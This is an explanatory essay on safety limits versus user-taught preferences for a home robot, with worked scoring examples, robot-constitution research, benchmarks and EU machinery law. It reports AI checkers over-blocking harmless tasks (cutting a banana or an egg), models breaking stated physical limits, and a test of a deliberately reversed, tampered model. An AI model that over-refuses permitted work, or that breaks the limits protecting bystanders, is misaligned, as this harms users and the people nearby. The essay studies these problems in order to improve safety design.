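### Limits can leave things out too

Supporters of user control can reply that a fixed limit, like a reward or a contract, can omit something important, because someone wrote it before deployment with certain situations in mind.

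Suppose a robot may move at 1 metre per second, but only at 0.2 metres per second when anyone is within 3 metres. The user has an asthma attack, and the robot is holding her inhaler 9 metres away. It covers the first 6 metres in 6 seconds and the last 3 metres in 15, so she waits 21 seconds instead of 9. If relatives are standing all along the route, the trip takes 45 seconds.

A rule to stop completely near people would be worse. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. That is sensible for a robot sorting boxes, but a home robot that followed the same rule without exceptions would stop before reaching its user and wait for her to leave.

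The designer could add an exception for emergencies, but would then have to decide who can declare one. If the user can, she may declare one just to get her coffee sooner. If the robot decides, it will make mistakes. Suppose 1 trip in 10,000 is a real emergency and the robot wrongly detects one on 1 percent of the others. It would then speed past people needlessly about 100 times for every real emergency.

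*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A robot that strictly obeyed Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids injuring a human being, might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Changing the rule to "minimize harm" would let it perform the surgery, but the robot would then have to weigh one harm against another, so the rule would no longer be a fixed limit.

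The reply shows that designers should keep limits few and revise them when they fail, but not that users should be able to remove them, because the guest still needs protection when nobody is having an asthma attack.

### User weights inside designer limits

The usual compromise is to let the user set the weights while the designer sets limits that no weights can override. The robot looks for the trajectory ξ that maximises

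w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

subject to cⱼ(ξ) ≤ dⱼ for every limit j

The user controls each weight w. The designer chooses what each limit measures, c, and the highest value it may take, d.

Suppose a guest is sitting beside the coffee table, and the designer requires the robot to keep hot drinks at least 30 centimetres from people. The robot can take three paths, all with an average tilt of 2 degrees. The weights on length and tilt are the same as before. One user again deducts 2 points for every metre of the path that passes above their laptop, and the other deducts 0.5.

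| Path | Length (m) | Metres above laptop | Distance from guest (cm) | First user's score | Second user's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight across | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Around the laptop, away from the guest | 1.4 | 0 | 80 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Around the laptop, past the guest | 1.1 | 0 | 10 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

Without the limit, both users' robots would carry hot coffee past the guest at 10 centimetres. With it, the first user's robot takes the long way round and the second user's goes straight across. The limit lowers the first user's score by 0.3 points and the second's by 0.1, and each still gets the best path that is safe for the guest.

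A penalty in the reward would protect the guest less reliably than a ban. Suppose the designer deducted 1 point for passing that close. The first user's robot would still take the long way round, which would score −1.6 against −2.3 for passing the guest. But if she taught it to give everything else five times as much weight, passing the guest would score −7.5 and the long way −8.0, so the robot would pass the guest. Designers can prevent this by limiting how far the weights can move, which would be one way to constrain the learning process, as Jeon and colleagues suggest.

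| Party | What they control |
| --- | --- |
| Designer | The features the robot measures, the 30-centimetre limit, the starting weights and how far one push moves a weight |
| User | The weights on path length, tilt and her belongings, and when the robot works |
| Public | Any minimum safety requirements that the law sets |
| Guest | Nothing directly |

The designer keeps more power than the formula shows, because the user can't set a weight on something the robot doesn't measure. The designer also has to decide what the robot does when every path breaks a limit, for instance when the guest leans across the table. And the 30-centimetre limit works only if the robot detects the guest.

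### Rules written in ordinary language

A rule such as "don't hand a child anything hot" is harder to express as a calculation than a distance limit. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore write rules in plain English, as what they call a robot constitution, and have a language model check each instruction against them.

The rules are generated from pictures of ordinary homes and offices. A model proposes a dangerous change to the scene, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. To improve a rule, a model invents a case in which the rule fails, amends the rule to cover that case and repeats the process.

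The researchers measured how often the model's verdicts on instructions matched those of human raters under each of 339 constitutions. To simulate a model that someone has tampered with, they repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution.

| Rules given to the model | Normal model | Reversed model | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
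| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| A generated set of 32 rules | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| The best set, with 128 rules | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

With a normal model, the best constitution added only about 4 percentage points. Most of its benefit came when the model's own judgement was corrupted, though the comparison somewhat overstates the constitutions' benefit because the model without rules was given a vaguer question. Amending the rules raised the average for one generated set from 68.7 to 80.6 percent but made Asimov's laws worse. The best set was roughly 50,000 words long (about 298,000 characters), which few owners would read.

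In live trials, the checker blocked someone from cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also blocked cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the first as a failure of common sense and the second as a moral question on which people disagree. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that people should review and edit each one before use. A factory, for example, might add a rule that robots freeze when people are near, which a hospital could not use.

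They write that "humans have the final say", but don't say which humans. If users can delete any rule, the constitution doesn't protect the guest. If only the manufacturer can edit it, a household that disagrees about eggs must accept the manufacturer's view. The test can't settle this, because it measures agreement with raters' shared judgements, not with the wishes of a particular household.

#### Whether robots keep to stated limits

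A model that judges instructions well may still break a limit when it has to act on what it sees. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) told models about a robot's physical limits, for example that it could not lift more than 20 kilograms, then asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Across 164 such tests, the models broke the stated limit between 38.6 and 75 percent of the time, depending on the model. Models the researchers trained to reason about the limits did better than any leading model they tested.

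Those results date from September 2025. In July 2026, Hansen and Xu reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2 was significantly better at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure. *ARC* (2026) points out that passing this test doesn't certify a whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site.

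Google DeepMind doesn't present its models as guaranteed protection either. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), bars developers from using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation. A robot company that uses the model therefore needs another way to enforce the limits that protect bystanders, such as a separate controller that measures distance and slows the robot.

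### What the law fixes

Some limits are too important to leave to either the manufacturer or the user. The European Union's main law on machine safety will soon be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006 and, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly, applies from 20 January 2027.

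The regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so a manufacturer would first have to check whether its coffee robot is such an appliance. It also excludes most motor vehicles, which have their own rules.

For robots the regulation does cover, legal responsibility can depend on what changes after the sale. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. According to Nemko, a certification company, whoever makes an unforeseen change affecting safety compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties, including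 a full conformity assessment.

A user who pushes the arm away from her laptop is using a learning feature that the manufacturer planned, so on this definition she has not substantially modified the robot. The company is still the robot's legal manufacturer, whatever she teaches it, so it has a good reason to limit what users can teach. Someone who hacked the robot to remove its speed limit would be in a different position.

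The regulation is strictest about machine learning in the parts that keep people safe. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. One is safety components that ensure safety functions and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A camera system that learns to detect people and stop the arm could fall into that category if a company sells it separately. The weight on a laptop would not, because the regulation defines a safety component as one whose failure would endanger people. This fits the compromise well, because an independent body assesses the limits while the user can still teach the weights.

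The detailed requirements for AI in machines are still unsettled. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. There are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, but its basic health and safety requirements will apply in the meantime.

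Technical standards also concentrate on injuries. Jindal and colleagues drew on ISO 10218-1:2025, which covers the physical hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. According to Parada, a key requirement of standards for such robots is that they stop when someone comes too close. None of these requirements specifies how much extra distance a robot should travel to avoid a laptop. The manufacturer decides that unless it lets the user decide.

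### Reward reports

People outside a company can challenge its choices only if they know what those choices were. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose that companies publish a "reward report" for each system that learns by maximising reward. The report would describe the kinds of feedback the system uses, the performance measures the designers considered, and their reasons for choosing the system's states, actions and rewards. It would also specify when the company must update the report, for example after tests of how the deployed system performs.

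In a report on the coffee robot, the designers might state that its reward is based on path length and tilt, that they tested it on empty tables, and that they will revise the report if users often push the arm for reasons no feature explains. The designers can't list omissions they haven't noticed, but a reader who saw that the tables were empty would probably ask whether the robot would carry coffee over a laptop.

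Gilbert and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to check these reports and courts to be able to use them. They argue that choosing a reward often amounts to making public policy. For example, a company that rewards its driverless cars for good traffic flow has to define good flow on roads that everyone shares. The argument is much weaker for a robot that serves coffee in one kitchen. If the robot learns from its user, the public part of the report would be the limits and the learning rule, while her weights could stay private.

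The proposal by itself gives outsiders information but no power. A guest who learned from a report that the robot may pass within 10 centimetres would still need a regulator or a court to change that distance.

### Learning about a user is not obeying her

Within the limits, a user's control depends on how the robot obtains her weights. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, in which a user changes the settings herself, from personalisation, in which the robot builds a model of her and adjusts its own behaviour. A robot that learns from pushes personalises itself, so it can change in ways she didn't intend or notice.

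One paper describes five risks of personalisation. Users may stop making decisions for themselves. The robot's model of them may become fixed on a stereotype or an early mistake. The robot may also manipulate them, expose their private lives or reduce them to a profile to optimise. The paper draws on published research and workshop debates with sixteen experts, and it acknowledges that the evidence for some risks is thin, especially for the claim that personalisation dehumanises people.

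The loss of independence is particularly hard to detect because it can look like success. If a robot anticipates everything its user wants, she corrects it less and finishes her chores sooner, so measures of efficiency improve. To detect the loss, researchers would have to test whether she can still do those chores without the robot.

Andriella and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Ask whether the robot needs to personalise its behaviour at all.
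- Discourage people from trusting or relying on it too much.
- Let users see what it has inferred about them, and let them pause, reset or override it.
- Keep checking its models of users for bias.
- Decide who is responsible when it causes harm.

The third matters most for user control. After two pushes, the coffee robot could show its user that it now avoids laptops and offer to undo the change. That might make a learning robot easier to predict, which Losey and colleagues' robot was not.

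Overrides also raise the question of when a robot should refuse its own user for her own good. Andriella and colleagues give the example of someone with diabetes who wants many ice lollies. They propose that users, medical experts and ethicists work out such cases together in advance, and warn that a robot that keeps overruling people will make them feel controlled. The case for a fixed limit is weaker here than it was for the guest, because the user bears the risk of her own choice, but it becomes stronger if she has dementia and can't judge that risk.

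### When users disagree

Fixed limits don't help when users want different things that are all safe. Suppose three people share the coffee robot. The laptop's owner would deduct 5 points for every metre the cup travels above it, and her two flatmates would deduct 0.5. The straight path scores −3.2 for her and −1.4 for each flatmate, while the detour away from the guest scores −1.6 for everyone.

| Rule for settling the disagreement | Path the robot takes |
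| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Straight |
| Highest total score | Detour (−4.8 against −6.0) |
| Best result for the worst-off person | Detour (−1.6 against −3.2) |

Majority voting doesn't account for how much the laptop matters to its owner. Adding up the scores does, but it assumes that a point means the same to everyone, and it rewards exaggeration. If one flatmate multiplied all his weights by 10, the totals would become −18.6 for the straight path and −19.2 for the detour, and he would get his way. Protecting the worst-off person can also reward exaggeration, because anyone can claim to be badly off.

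A robot that doesn't track who is pushing it follows none of these rules and does what the last person to push it wanted. Under Losey and colleagues' learning rule, two pushes from the owner bring the laptop weight to −1.2, and the robot takes the detour. One push back from a flatmate raises the weight to −0.6, and the robot goes straight across again. One more push from the owner returns it to the detour. Over time, this favours whoever is at home most.

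The robot could instead recognise each person and let owners decide about their own belongings. That would settle the laptop dispute, but not disputes over things nobody owns, such as how noisy the robot may be in the evening. The robot would also have to keep a separate record of each person's preferences. Andriella and colleagues ask how to stop others in the household from seeing those records, especially when they concern children or older people. They also think some conflicts between users may have no clearly correct answer. The designer still has to choose a rule before the robot enters the home, and could state it in the reward report so that people know how the robot will treat them before they share the robot.
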